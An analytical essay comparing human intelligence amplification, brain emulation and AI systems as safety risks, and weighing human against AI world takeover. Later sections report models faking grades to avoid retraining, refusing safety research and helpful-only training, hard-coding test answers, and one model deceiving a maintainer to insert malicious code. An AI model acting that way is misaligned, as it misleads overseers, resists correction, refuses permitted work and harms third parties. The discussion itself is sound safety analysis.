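Many people would rather trust a brilliant human than an equally brilliant machine, even though the human might seem more dangerous because nobody can shut her down or retrain her. OpenAI could do both with the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model behind them. But the human starts out with human motives, and parents, teachers and friends have about twenty years to influence her and find out what she is like. Her abilities change slowly, and there is only one of her, so she needs other people's help with anything large.

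Some of these advantages have little to do with being human. A developer could run a single copy of a machine at human speed, and it would be as slow and as outnumbered as the amplified person is. If most of her safety comes from slowness and small numbers, a faster way of amplifying people would remove it.

Human motives don't guarantee good behaviour either, as psychopaths show. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026), a forum post in favour of amplifying human intelligence, thought that superintelligent humans with bad goals might be worse than machines with bad goals, because emotion, tribalism and bias drive people. Another pointed out that groups who consider others genetically inferior have usually mistreated them, and imagined Bulgarians who adopt the technology looking down on Romanians who ban it. The reply was that amplified children would vary so much, and come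 from so many places, that they wouldn't form a clearly separate group. That seems plausible while the gains are small and most parents can get them, but if the children were 50 IQ points ahead, everyone could see the difference.

The most intelligent people alive give some evidence about what slightly more intelligent people would be like. In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on reasoning tests before they were 13. By age 38, many had become professors, lawyers, doctors, engineers and executives. These are the careers one would expect of people with ordinary human ambitions and unusual ability. People far above the present range of intelligence might be different, and there are none to study.

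### How cleverer people might make AI safer

Even a harmless genius can raise or lower the danger from machines by helping to build dangerous ones or to prevent them. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He assumes that a general AI, one that matches people at nearly all mental work, would kill everyone unless researchers had first solved a very hard alignment problem. Both his hopes and his fears about amplification matter less to anyone who finds this assumption too pessimistic.

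Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky considers amplifying human intelligence a way out, perhaps the main one, if people can delay general AI for long enough. As he understands it, Yudkowsky hopes that very clever people would solve alignment.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is a reversal test. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one. He concludes that more intelligence would probably make people safer. His first claim is the weak point, because a less intelligent species might never have invented nuclear weapons or computers, and so might have faced less risk of destroying itself.

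His argument from ideas is stronger. If a mistake with AI kills everyone, researchers can't learn from it, so they have to understand the problem in advance. People who only want to build something powerful can fail many times and learn from each failure. Extra intelligence should therefore help careful people more than reckless ones.

Benson-Tilsen also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger sooner, as someone familiar with exponential growth worries about a pandemic when it has caused only a thousand cases. AI researchers would find it harder to continue if nearly everyone who was obviously cleverer than them called their work lethal. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, fewer people would want to risk building a machine that might do it.

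A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's companion piece, doubted that intelligence leads people to see the danger. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, later corrected to six or seven million, and noted that almost none of them work on the risks of AI, even though the subject is now famous. He inferred that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Someone replied that this was probably the most important open question in the debate. The observation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people, however intelligent, work on whatever they trained for. But it does suggest that clever people won't work on the problem merely because they could understand it.

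### How cleverer people might make AI more dangerous

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could find to think amplification would raise the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, and he still thinks amplification would probably help. He also assumes anyone could have it, because he considers restricting it to good people impractical and unfair.

His main worry is that amplification would speed up some kinds of work more than others. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas and needs little equipment. Blue work depends more on difficult thinking, so amplification would speed it up more. It is also harder to regulate, because it doesn't need the large data centres that inspectors can find. Red work would gain less directly from the extra intelligence, but its high salaries and prestige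 would attract many amplified people.

Regulation would benefit less than either. People already know how to explain the danger of AI to politicians, but they lack time for meetings, for the public to be persuaded and for governments to negotiate. A few cleverer researchers can't speed up any of that.

Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous AI is 20 years of research away and a solution to alignment is 30 years away. Regulation strong enough to stop dangerous AI would take 15 years, including 10 years of persuasion and negotiation. Amplification then doubles the speed of all research but does not speed up persuasion or negotiation.

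| Years until | Without amplification | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 20 | 10 |
| A solution to alignment | 30 | 15 |
| Effective regulation | 15 | 12.5 |

Without amplification, regulation arrives five years before dangerous AI, but with amplification it arrives two and a half years after. Alignment isn't solved in time in either case, so doubling the speed of alignment research saves no lives. To change that, amplification would have to help alignment much more than it helped the rest of AI research.

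Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect the opposite. Capability researchers can run many experiments at once, and each new method can be combined with others. Alignment researchers can't yet study the machines that worry them most, and they have to learn most of the known obstacles before they know where to look. More of their work therefore has to be done in sequence, so adding people helps less. Alignment needs a few extraordinarily clever people, while capability research also benefits from many moderately clever ones. If he is right, mild amplification might be worse than strong amplification, because it would mainly produce moderately clever people.

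Other mechanisms concern the amplified people themselves:

- Societies have learned to persuade, catch and punish people of ordinary ability, and might do all three badly with people far outside that range.
- Parents who ignore warnings about a new technology may raise children who ignore warnings about AI.
- If other people persecuted the children, some might grow up reckless or indifferent to society.
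- A close community of amplified people might all make the same mistake, and outsiders might trust them too much to notice.
- Higher intelligence need not bring wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without an adult's self-control.

Most of these could in principle be checked against clever people who already exist, but the one about societies losing control could not. It matters most for the comparison with machines because it removes part of the amplified person's advantage. Her upbringing makes her safer only if her parents and teachers can tell what she is thinking. If she is 30 or 50 IQ points above the cleverest of them, they may be much like a developer testing a model that can detect when it is being tested.

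### Is harm easier than benefit?

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made an argument that doesn't depend on AI. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their warning that people may soon live in a world where "a single satanic character could eradicate all life on Earth".

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, sets out their argument in five claims:

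- It is much easier to cause great harm than to bring equally great benefits.
- Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to harm millions of people.
- In a population of billions, some people will want to.
- Moral enhancement strong enough to prevent this doesn't exist and probably won't exist soon.
- Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until moral enhancement arrives.

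The amplified people in this argument may be entirely well-meaning. They make discoveries, and somebody else misuses them. Suppose N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each would independently choose to with probability p. The chance that at least one of them would is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People with the means | One in 10 million would use them | One in 100 million would |
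|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 9.5% |

If ten million people are able to cause a catastrophe, the danger is serious even when almost all of them are harmless. Moral enhancement that made people ten times less likely to want a catastrophe would cut the risk from 63% to 9.5%, but only if it reached the most dangerous people, who are unlikely to volunteer. This helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wanted safe and effective moral enhancement to be compulsory.

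Harris, a bioethicist, disputes the claim about harm. Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes, and said that one can almost never save as many in that time. Harris calls this absurd, because someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more than 32. In December 2009, Jasper Schuringa, a passenger, stopped a man from blowing up an airliner with 290 people on board.

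Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that such rescues are possible only when somebody is already in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will have the chance to save that many. The smallpox campaign took about ten years and had to reach every country, while releasing the virus at major airports could start an epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes one card but stands only if nearly all stay in place.

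Their reply seems right about harm in general. But crashing a car needs no enhancement, so the example doesn't show that cleverer people would do more damage. Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry and reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks that good results, being harder to achieve than bad ones, must depend more on intelligence and so benefit more from extra intelligence. Healing with a knife, for example, takes a surgeon years of study that wounding someone doesn't require.

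The effect of more intelligence on safety depends on whether people can already cause the harm in question. If they can, as with cars and nuclear weapons, more intelligence would mainly help prevent it. Other harms, such as those from a new pathogen or a general AI, first require a discovery, even if they would be easy to cause afterwards. More intelligence would help prevent these harms too, but it would also hasten the discovery that makes them possible.

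Harris also objects that moral improvement is largely cognitive improvement. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, which education can correct. He also fears that a drug that weakened hostile feelings would weaken good ones too, such as anger at a torturer, and would leave people less free to choose between right and wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that someone who had the treatment would act for the same reasons as the most moral people today, whom nobody considers unfree.

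Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, argues that the proposal could delay moral enhancement. Nobody can yet make people more altruistic with drugs or genes, and finding out how would take a lot of science, which cognitive enhancement would speed up. She adds that slowing science is dangerous in other ways, since cleverer engineers and economists might deal with climate change in time when people otherwise might not. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that the proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement.

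Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to pause cognitive enhancement. They had said only that progress was worse in one respect, and they see no reason not to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the research going into the latter. This leaves little practical disagreement. Their argument still gives a reason to worry about which kind of enhancement arrives first, but it applies just as much to a machine that makes discoveries for anyone who asks.

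### How fast could people become cleverer?

Embryo selection is the route with the clearest estimates. A clinic fertilises several eggs, predicts each embryo's IQ from its DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted IQ. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If the best of N embryos is expected to be k standard deviations above average, the expected gain is 7.5k points.

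We get a standard deviation of 7.5 if genes with simple additive effects account for half of the variation in IQ, half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings, and the DNA test captures all of it (15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5). The last condition is very optimistic. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that selecting among ten embryos with even an ideal test of the usual kind would gain only about 6 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 3.9, which gives the rest of the last column.

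| Embryos to choose from | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain in IQ points, the critic's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.6 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of embryos to choose from adds less to the expected gain in intelligence than the one before. Most couples who use IVF have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the selected embryo may not implant.

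Companies already sell embryo selection, mostly to reduce the risk of disease. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that one American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed gains of more than six IQ points. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why customers should ask how a company tested its predictions. A genetic score can seem accurate because it picks out families that do well for social reasons. That doesn't help parents choose between two embryos from the same family, so researchers have to check whether the score predicts differences between siblings.

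Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected much larger changes if scientists could turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. This would allow *iterated embryo selection*, in which a laboratory selects the best embryos, makes eggs and sperm from their cells, uses these to create new embryos and repeats the process. Many generations of selection would then take less time than one childhood, and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from skin cells, but nobody has reported a human birth by this method. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make very large gains technically possible within five or ten years.

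Ordinary selection would add few highly intelligent people for a long time. Suppose 100,000 couples a year used it for 20 years and every child gained the full 11.5 points. If the spread of scores stayed the same, about 1.3% of these two million children would have an IQ above 145, instead of the usual 0.13%. That would add about 23,000 people to the six or seven million who already score that high, an increase of less than 0.5%. An increase this small should ease fears of a new elite, but it also weakens the hope that selection will solve alignment.

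These children also need time to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area* estimates that a child born today would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher, and so would start work around 2050. AI companies replace their models within months. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be more than 80% confident of general AI within 15 years. He guesses that getting strong amplification in 40 years instead of 50 would still lower existential risk by about a percentage point. He also puts a pause in AI development first, which is necessary because his plan works only if general AI takes a long time to arrive or people delay it.

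Brain implants would avoid the twenty-year wait, since surgeons could give them to adults. So far they only restore lost abilities. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Francis Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in September 2025 that 12 people had its device. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. If one did, it would remove some of the safety that slowness provides, because an adult might gain in months what a child gains over an entire upbringing.

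### Brain emulation as a test

A brain emulation would have a human character without human biology. It would begin with the motives of the person whose brain it reproduced, but its owner could copy it, speed it up and edit it. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through 25 years in about nine days. An emulation should be nearly as safe as an amplified person if that person's safety comes from human motives, but nearly as dangerous as any other machine if it comes mostly from humans being slow and few in number.

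This is still a thought experiment. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) suggests that detailed human emulations may be decades away, if possible at all, although AI might speed up the research.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presents a case for emulation that she developed with Carl Shulman. She doesn't expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design an AI faster than human researchers could. She asks whether they would also do it more safely. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If a country had a similar lead and its researchers were emulations running a thousand times faster than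 people, they would have 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures before anyone caught up.

Emulations would have other advantages as safety researchers. Institutions could prepare for them because they would be more or less human. Faster computers would speed up both the emulations and the AI programs they were testing, so the programs wouldn't seem to them to get faster. Developers could also test the same emulation repeatedly from the same starting point, until they knew how it behaved in a particular job.

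Salamon describes how the same abilities could go wrong. A government could save a loyal worker's mind when it was most loyal and restore that version whenever doubts appeared. A "clan" of copies of one person could take over by outcompeting everybody else or by hacking. Competition could also favour emulations whose owners had removed everything except their job skills. All of this could happen even if the original person had no bad motives.

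Bradley and Saad describe what making an emulation safe might involve. In their story, set in 2080, a company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tricks her into believing she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her mind, and repeats this for millions of subjective years. It makes her afraid of thoughts it doesn't want and averse to reflecting on her own values. It then sells copies of her, including special editions for armies and totalitarian governments.

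Bradley and Saad argue that this would be a grave wrong to a conscious being. It also weakens the claim that emulations would be safe because they are human. If Emma's human motives were enough to make her safe, the company wouldn't need to change them. Once it has changed them, her good behaviour comes as much from engineering as from the volunteers. A company that refused to do this would have a more human emulation but less control over it.

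### When emulation would be safest

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived earlier. On slower computers, emulations would run more slowly or in smaller numbers, so their effects would be more gradual. If the technology arrived after computers had become much faster, owners could run huge numbers of emulations almost at once.

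They also suggest, with less confidence, that people should scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. A large group of different people would presumably be safer than a few minds copied many times, since its members could disagree.

Computer security matters most in their analysis, because an emulation needs computer time as a person needs food.

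| | If owners can protect their computers | If computer time is easy to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of emulation | Comparatively safe | Likely to destabilise relations between states |
| Publishing the technology | Makes it safer | May make it more dangerous |

An emulation that wants a thousand copies of itself has to persuade someone to pay for them, unless computer security fails and it can take what it needs. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to think computers could be secure. The attack on Hugging Face twelve years later makes this look optimistic, although AI might also help defenders.

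The analysis would apply almost unchanged to an AI system with no human motives. How dangerous the emulations are depends mostly on hardware, theft and rivalry, and little on the character of the person who was scanned.

### The case against emulation research

Trying to build emulations might be dangerous even if the emulations themselves would be safe. Scientists would probably learn to reproduce some of the brain's mechanisms, such as the way neurons learn, before they could emulate a whole brain. AI developers could then use those mechanisms to build more capable machines with no human character. On this view, a project that succeeded completely would be very valuable, but one that got between 5% and 95% of the way would do harm, and most projects would end up in that range.

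Salamon had already pointed out that emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and a better understanding of how neurons compute, and that all three would also speed up AI modelled on the brain. She was unsure whether emulation or this kind of AI would benefit more.

A single project might try to keep its partial results secret, but it would have to do so for many years and with a very large staff. Another answer is to copy the brain without trying to understand it, which fits Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for scanning early. But a scan can't record everything a neuron does, so researchers would probably have to test models of small pieces of the brain and use machine learning to fill in what they couldn't measure.

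Filling the gaps this way would also weaken the reason for wanting an emulation. The emulation might behave exactly like the original person for half a minute but learn through an algorithm that no human brain uses, so over days or weeks its behaviour could drift away from hers. Neuroscience has so far produced few of the ideas in today's AI systems. The fear may therefore be exaggerated, or the research may not have got far enough yet to be useful.

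### Would human values survive the change?

An amplified person's motives are reassuring only if she keeps them. Small changes to a brain can unintentionally alter what people want. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom were taking dopamine agonists, which are prescribed to treat movement problems. They found problems such as compulsive gambling, buying or eating in 17% of the patients taking these drugs, compared with 7% of those who weren't.

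Embryo selection carries less risk of this kind. Parents choose among children they could have had anyway, so a modest gain leaves a child well within the normal range of human character. A commenter on *New cause area* worried that genes for intelligence might also make people antisocial or mentally ill. Benson-Tilsen replied that IQ has a slight positive correlation with autism, about 0.2, but tends to correlate negatively with other psychiatric conditions. These correlations also come from the normal range, but after many rounds of iterated selection, the children would have combinations of genes that nobody has ever had.

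Emulations could change much faster than people. Suppose, for illustration, that each major change to a mind has a 98% chance of leaving its values intact. Someone who went through one change every ten years would have a 90% chance of keeping her values through all five changes in half a century. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a person, and went through one change in each month of its own time, would go through a hundred changes in about three days and have a 13% chance of keeping its values.

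Unlike her, the emulation could keep an unaltered copy of itself as a safeguard, to examine each new version and restore the old one if something had gone wrong. But the copy would have to recognise the problem, and a much cleverer version might hide it or persuade the copy that the new values were an improvement. Sometimes the new values would be an improvement. People often endorse changes in their own values that their younger selves would have rejected, so it isn't obvious which version should decide.

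Salamon warns that an emulated brain can become inhuman quickly once someone starts to edit it. Its values can also change without editing. An emulation that spent a thousand years of its own time with only copies of itself for company would have had a life unlike any human's.

### How much of the safety is human?

Human motives mainly make an intelligence less likely to want to do serious harm, while slowness and small numbers mainly limit what it can do if it wants to. Different routes to greater intelligence provide different combinations of these protections.

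| Intelligence | Human motives | Slow | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child from embryo selection | Yes | Yes | Yes, for decades |
| Adult with a powerful implant | Yes, unless the implant changes them | Less so | Depends on cost and surgery |
| Brain emulation | At first | No | No |
| One AI system held to human speed | Partly, from human text | Until someone removes the limit | Until someone copies it |
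| AI model in wide use | Partly, from human text | No | No |

Copying makes it riskier to rely on human motives, because copies of one person, like copies of one AI model, would tend to be all safe or all dangerous. A company would need to examine only one person and could choose that person carefully. But it would have to rely entirely on that examination, and a clever psychopath would have a strong motive to volunteer and might pass.

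A fast emulation of a kind person might therefore be safer than a machine with unknown goals, but we would be relying almost entirely on her kindness. Much of an amplified child's safety comes from limits that would also hold back someone cruel. An AI system running as a single copy at human speed would have similar limits, and developers who were unsure of its goals would be wise to impose them. They would also have to keep those limits when a competitor removed its own. The child's limits require no such decision, because nobody knows how to make a million copies of her or raise her in nine days.

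## Would a takeover by people be better or worse than a takeover by AI?

A person who seized the world with the help of AI would no longer be slow or outnumbered, because machines would think and act for her. She would be free of most of the limits that make an amplified child safer. She would differ from a machine that seized the world for itself mainly in what she wanted and how long she stayed in charge.

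In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, leans towards the view that a takeover by AI might do less harm than one by people. He calls the piece a rough research note. Readers debated it on a forum where he also posted it. One of them, who noticed that people were reading the "might" in the title as "will", still expected a human takeover to be better after reading the arguments.

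### Better behaved than the average person

Davidson starts by comparing ordinary people with today's AI systems. He thinks people fall well short of their own moral standards, while current models are kinder, more patient and more honest. He attributes the difference to what people and models have been rewarded for. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and selfishness still often pays within a lifetime. Developers reward models for being helpful, honest and harmless. They can also watch nearly everything a model does in training, which parents can't do with a child.

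But developers can reward a model only for seeming kind. A commenter in the forum discussion argued that a clever enough system would behave well in training whatever its goals, so training couldn't distinguish kind systems from ones waiting for a chance to misbehave. Davidson accepts that superhuman systems will be harder to oversee, but hopes that developers can work up to them in stages. The experiments on temptation also give his premise mixed support. Models gave more altruistic answers to moral dilemmas than Americans did, but GPT-4 and its contemporaries were far more likely than people to cheat for a dishonest boss.

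Another commenter compared AI systems to chain restaurants, which often treat customers better than a single owner does because they have more reputation to lose. Someone replied that this effect must be huge for AI, since one model's bad behaviour reflects on millions of copies and on the company behind them. This is a good reason to expect models to be polite, but it gives little reason to trust one that has taken over, because it would no longer depend on customers.

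### The kind of person, and the kind of machine, that would do it

Davidson compares the people who would seize power with the AI systems that would, because average people and average models don't. He gives the values of future AI systems a better average than human values. He also gives them a far wider spread, because we know roughly how much human values vary but much less about what future AI systems will value.

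Suppose, with invented figures, that we score everyone's values by human moral standards. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3, which mostly represents our ignorance of what developers will produce. Anyone who scores below −2 seizes power given the chance. If a group has average μ and standard deviation σ, the members below a cut-off c have an average score of

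μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The cut-off for people is two standard deviations below the average, which makes the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) about 2.37. For AI systems it is one standard deviation below, which makes the ratio about 1.53.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
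| Average score of the whole group | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Share below −2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| Average score of those below −2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

The AI systems are better on average, but because they vary more than people do, they produce worse rulers, and produce them about seven times as often. If they varied only as much as people, only about one in 740 would fall below the cut-off, and those would average about −2.3, slightly better than the people below it.

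Davidson thinks a human takeover is more dangerous than this suggests. He expects anyone who seizes power for themselves to be self-obsessed and to have the dark traits that Althaus and Baumann describe, so extremely bad outcomes may be more likely than a bell curve implies.

Hardly anyone would have the opportunity to use AI to take over the world, apart from some heads of government, the leaders of AI companies and anyone who managed to steal a model. One forum commenter pointed out that a thief would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or a government. If developers kept their models secure, the people in control would probably be a better group.

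There might also be few different AI minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a few companies running a million copies of their best models would amount to about ten minds, which would decide almost everything. The averages in the table are a guide to what to expect, but with so few people and so few AI minds, the actual ruler could be far from either average.

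### Disobedient but decent

Davidson then corrects this picture. He thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on how much it respects law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. An agent that judged actions purely by their results would want power even if it hoped to use it to cure every disease. An AI takeover would therefore show mainly that developers had failed to make the system corrigible. They would probably also have done worse than they hoped at giving it good values, but corrigibility may be harder to instil.

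We can add this to the calculation by moving the cut-off to a separate trait, the willingness to accept limits. People seize power if they are two standard deviations below the human average on this trait, and AI systems if they are one below theirs, so the shares stay at 2.3% and 16%. Let ρ be the correlation between this trait and good values. The average value score among those who seize power is then

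μ − ρ × σ × φ(z) / Φ(z).

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 for people, because those who break rules tend to be callous in other ways, and 0.3 for AI systems. People who seize power now average 0 − 0.8 × 1 × 2.37 = −1.9, and AI systems that do average 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.53 = −0.4. This reverses the order, so the AI systems would be better rulers on average.

The answer depends on both correlations, and nobody appears to have measured either. If we keep 0.8 for people, the machines are again the worse rulers if their correlation is above about 0.63. If both groups have the same correlation, the machines are better rulers only when it is below about 0.45.

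Experiments on today's models give conflicting evidence about the correlation. Models that learned to write insecure code or to cheat on programming tasks also became malicious in unrelated ways, which suggests that bad traits tend to occur together and that the correlation is high. But Claude Opus 4.8 gave dishonest grades when honest ones would have trained ethical refusals out of later models. It seems to have disobeyed because of its values, which suggests a lower correlation.

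Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described similar behaviour in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He had heard of Claude models making up excuses to avoid safety research they disliked. In one test, Claude often refused to help train another model to do whatever users asked, although Anthropic might well need such a model for its own work. Greenblatt thinks that if developers give a system long-run goals as well as rules against taking over, it may learn the goals more deeply than the rules.

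A system like this is the decent but disobedient machine in Davidson's argument, but Greenblatt doesn't find it reassuring. Anthropic asks Claude to be good and virtuous but doesn't settle what those words mean, and people disagree about them. Claude's understanding of them may come from training data that no outsider has seen, or from an accident of training that even Anthropic wouldn't have wanted.

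### What a machine might want

Davidson concedes that human values have one clear advantage. Nearly everyone likes friendship, love, games and pleasure, so even a selfish human ruler would probably leave some of these in the world, whereas an AI might fill it with something no human could see any value in.

Davidson doubts that an AI's goals would be alien to people, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that people and machines both pick up. A forum commenter objected that systems trained by trial and error often learn a goal their trainers never intended. One system that was supposed to recognise tumours had learned to recognise the rulers that doctors often lay beside them in photographs. Someone else replied that this goal is still easy to state in human terms, so it doesn't count against Davidson's view. That is correct but offers little comfort, because a goal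 that is easy to state, such as making paperclips, can still be dangerous.

Davidson takes changes in training more seriously. As developers run out of internet text, they rely more on automatically scored tasks, which reward drives such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly need. An AI ruler with those drives might use most of the future for something worthless. Davidson still expects some kindness from the rest of the training to survive, and therefore expects such a future to have a good deal of value. He suggests that developers train programming models in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes score them on how well they treat people.

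Events since then support the worry more than the hope. Greenblatt told Patel that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cheated in one narrow way, by writing programs that contained the answers to the tests. Some later models pursue a high score much more generally. As Greenblatt understands it, Anthropic's Mythos tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the maintainer rejected the code, the model opened a second account and posed as a user who needed the change.

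In the calculation, this sort of training would lower the AI systems' average. If that average fell from 1 to below about −0.5, the AI rulers would again be worse than the human ones, even with a correlation of only 0.3.

Several people in the forum discussion thought the disagreement was about how hard alignment is. If it is very hard, almost any system able to take over will have bad goals, so we learn little about its goals from the takeover. If it is easy, a system that takes over may have nearly the right goals. One commenter added that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should look at the borderline cases, where developers narrowly succeed or narrowly fail. A system they narrowly failed to align is more likely to have kept some human values.

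### Would anyone be left?

Many of Davidson's critics see extinction as the biggest difference between the two kinds of takeover, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas a machine could easily have a goal that leaves no room for people. A commenter replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this claim about people. Conquerors have spared their followers partly because they needed them. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions of others, and he might have killed nearly everybody if he could have replaced anyone he chose with a machine.

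The counter-argument was that even tyrants want other people to love or fear them, which dead people can't do. The first commenter predicted that AI companions would satisfy tyrants just as well, since developers could make them funnier, braver and more attractive than any human courtier. Neither of them had evidence about rulers, but the prediction isn't absurd, since many people already enjoy the company of chatbots.

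Some people also wouldn't mind human extinction in itself. Forethought, which published Davidson's note, cites Andrew Critch's term for such views, "successionism". If even one of the few people able to take over were a successionist, we couldn't assume that every human ruler would keep humanity going.

### Cruelty and blunders

An indifferent machine might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to torment them, because causing pain doesn't help with most goals. People sometimes want to cause pain for its own sake, out of sadism or revenge, and Davidson counts this heavily against human rulers. A commenter listed other reasons people hurt one another, including envy, religious dogma, tradition and ideas of justice, and thought a machine would lack most of them unless somebody put them there.

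A future can be worse than an empty universe. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss a scale that runs from a universe used for some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, up to the best achievable future. They allow that some outcomes could fall below the bottom of this scale. Greenblatt guesses that even broadly democratic human control would achieve only 10% to 20% of what is possible, because people wouldn't think hard about what to do with so many resources. Human rule therefore starts with less of an advantage over AI rule than people tend to assume.

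A small chance of great cruelty could cancel that advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best future is worth 100 and an AI takeover leaves a future worth 0. A merely selfish human ruler produces a future worth 10, and a cruel one produces a future worth −50. If the chance of cruelty is p, human takeover is better on average only if

10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p > 0,

which means that p has to be below one in six. If the cruel future is worth −100, p has to be below one in eleven.

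How bad the future could get under a cruel ruler depends on how far the cruelty reaches. One forum commenter thought that dictators rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fine and only the part near the ruler would be dreadful. Another answered that many people have ugly opinions about how everyone everywhere should live, and that a ruler who only wanted to survive would seize distant resources instead of leaving them to free people.

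Davidson offers a different reason for hope, which is that selfish people often harm others for gain, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have very little to gain. The historical support for this is limited. Stalin, for example, had already defeated every serious rival when he began the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938.

Human rulers also cause harm they don't intend. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials who were afraid to disappoint Mao reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. Davidson thinks competence matters a great deal because a world ruler would face stranger problems, such as threats from equally powerful rivals. He expects any AI able to take over to be clever enough to avoid enormous blunders. A human ruler could do equally well by following AI advice, but only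 if he wanted to hear it and the AIs gave him the kind of bad news that Mao's officials hid.

Competence makes a ruler better only if its goals are tolerable. A capable AI with worthless goals would waste more of the future than an incompetent ruler would.

### How long each might rule

The total harm a regime does depends on how long it lasts as well as how much harm it does each year. Suppose a human regime has a 2% chance each year of falling or reforming. It would last 50 years on average and have a 13% chance of surviving a century. An AI regime with a 0.01% chance each year would last 10,000 years on average and have a 99% chance of surviving a century. Even if the human regime did a hundred times as much harm each year, the AI regime would on average do twice as much in total.

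Death has ended much bad human rule by giving a ruler's successors a chance to change course, but they often don't take it. Stalin's successors freed more than a million prisoners within months of his death in 1953, and Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco died. But *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. The Kim family, for example, has ruled North Korea since 1948.

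A commenter in the forum discussion thought all but the very worst human takeovers would be much easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, because human rulers grow old, can be persuaded, and care about at least some of what other people care about. Another commenter objected that anyone who seized the world would immediately ask his AI systems how to keep it, and that these systems might protect him from assassins and old age and remove his need for human company. The first commenter agreed, but still thought a person would be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence.

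| | Human ruler today | Human ruler with very advanced AI | AI ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Certain within decades | Perhaps avoidable | No natural lifespan |
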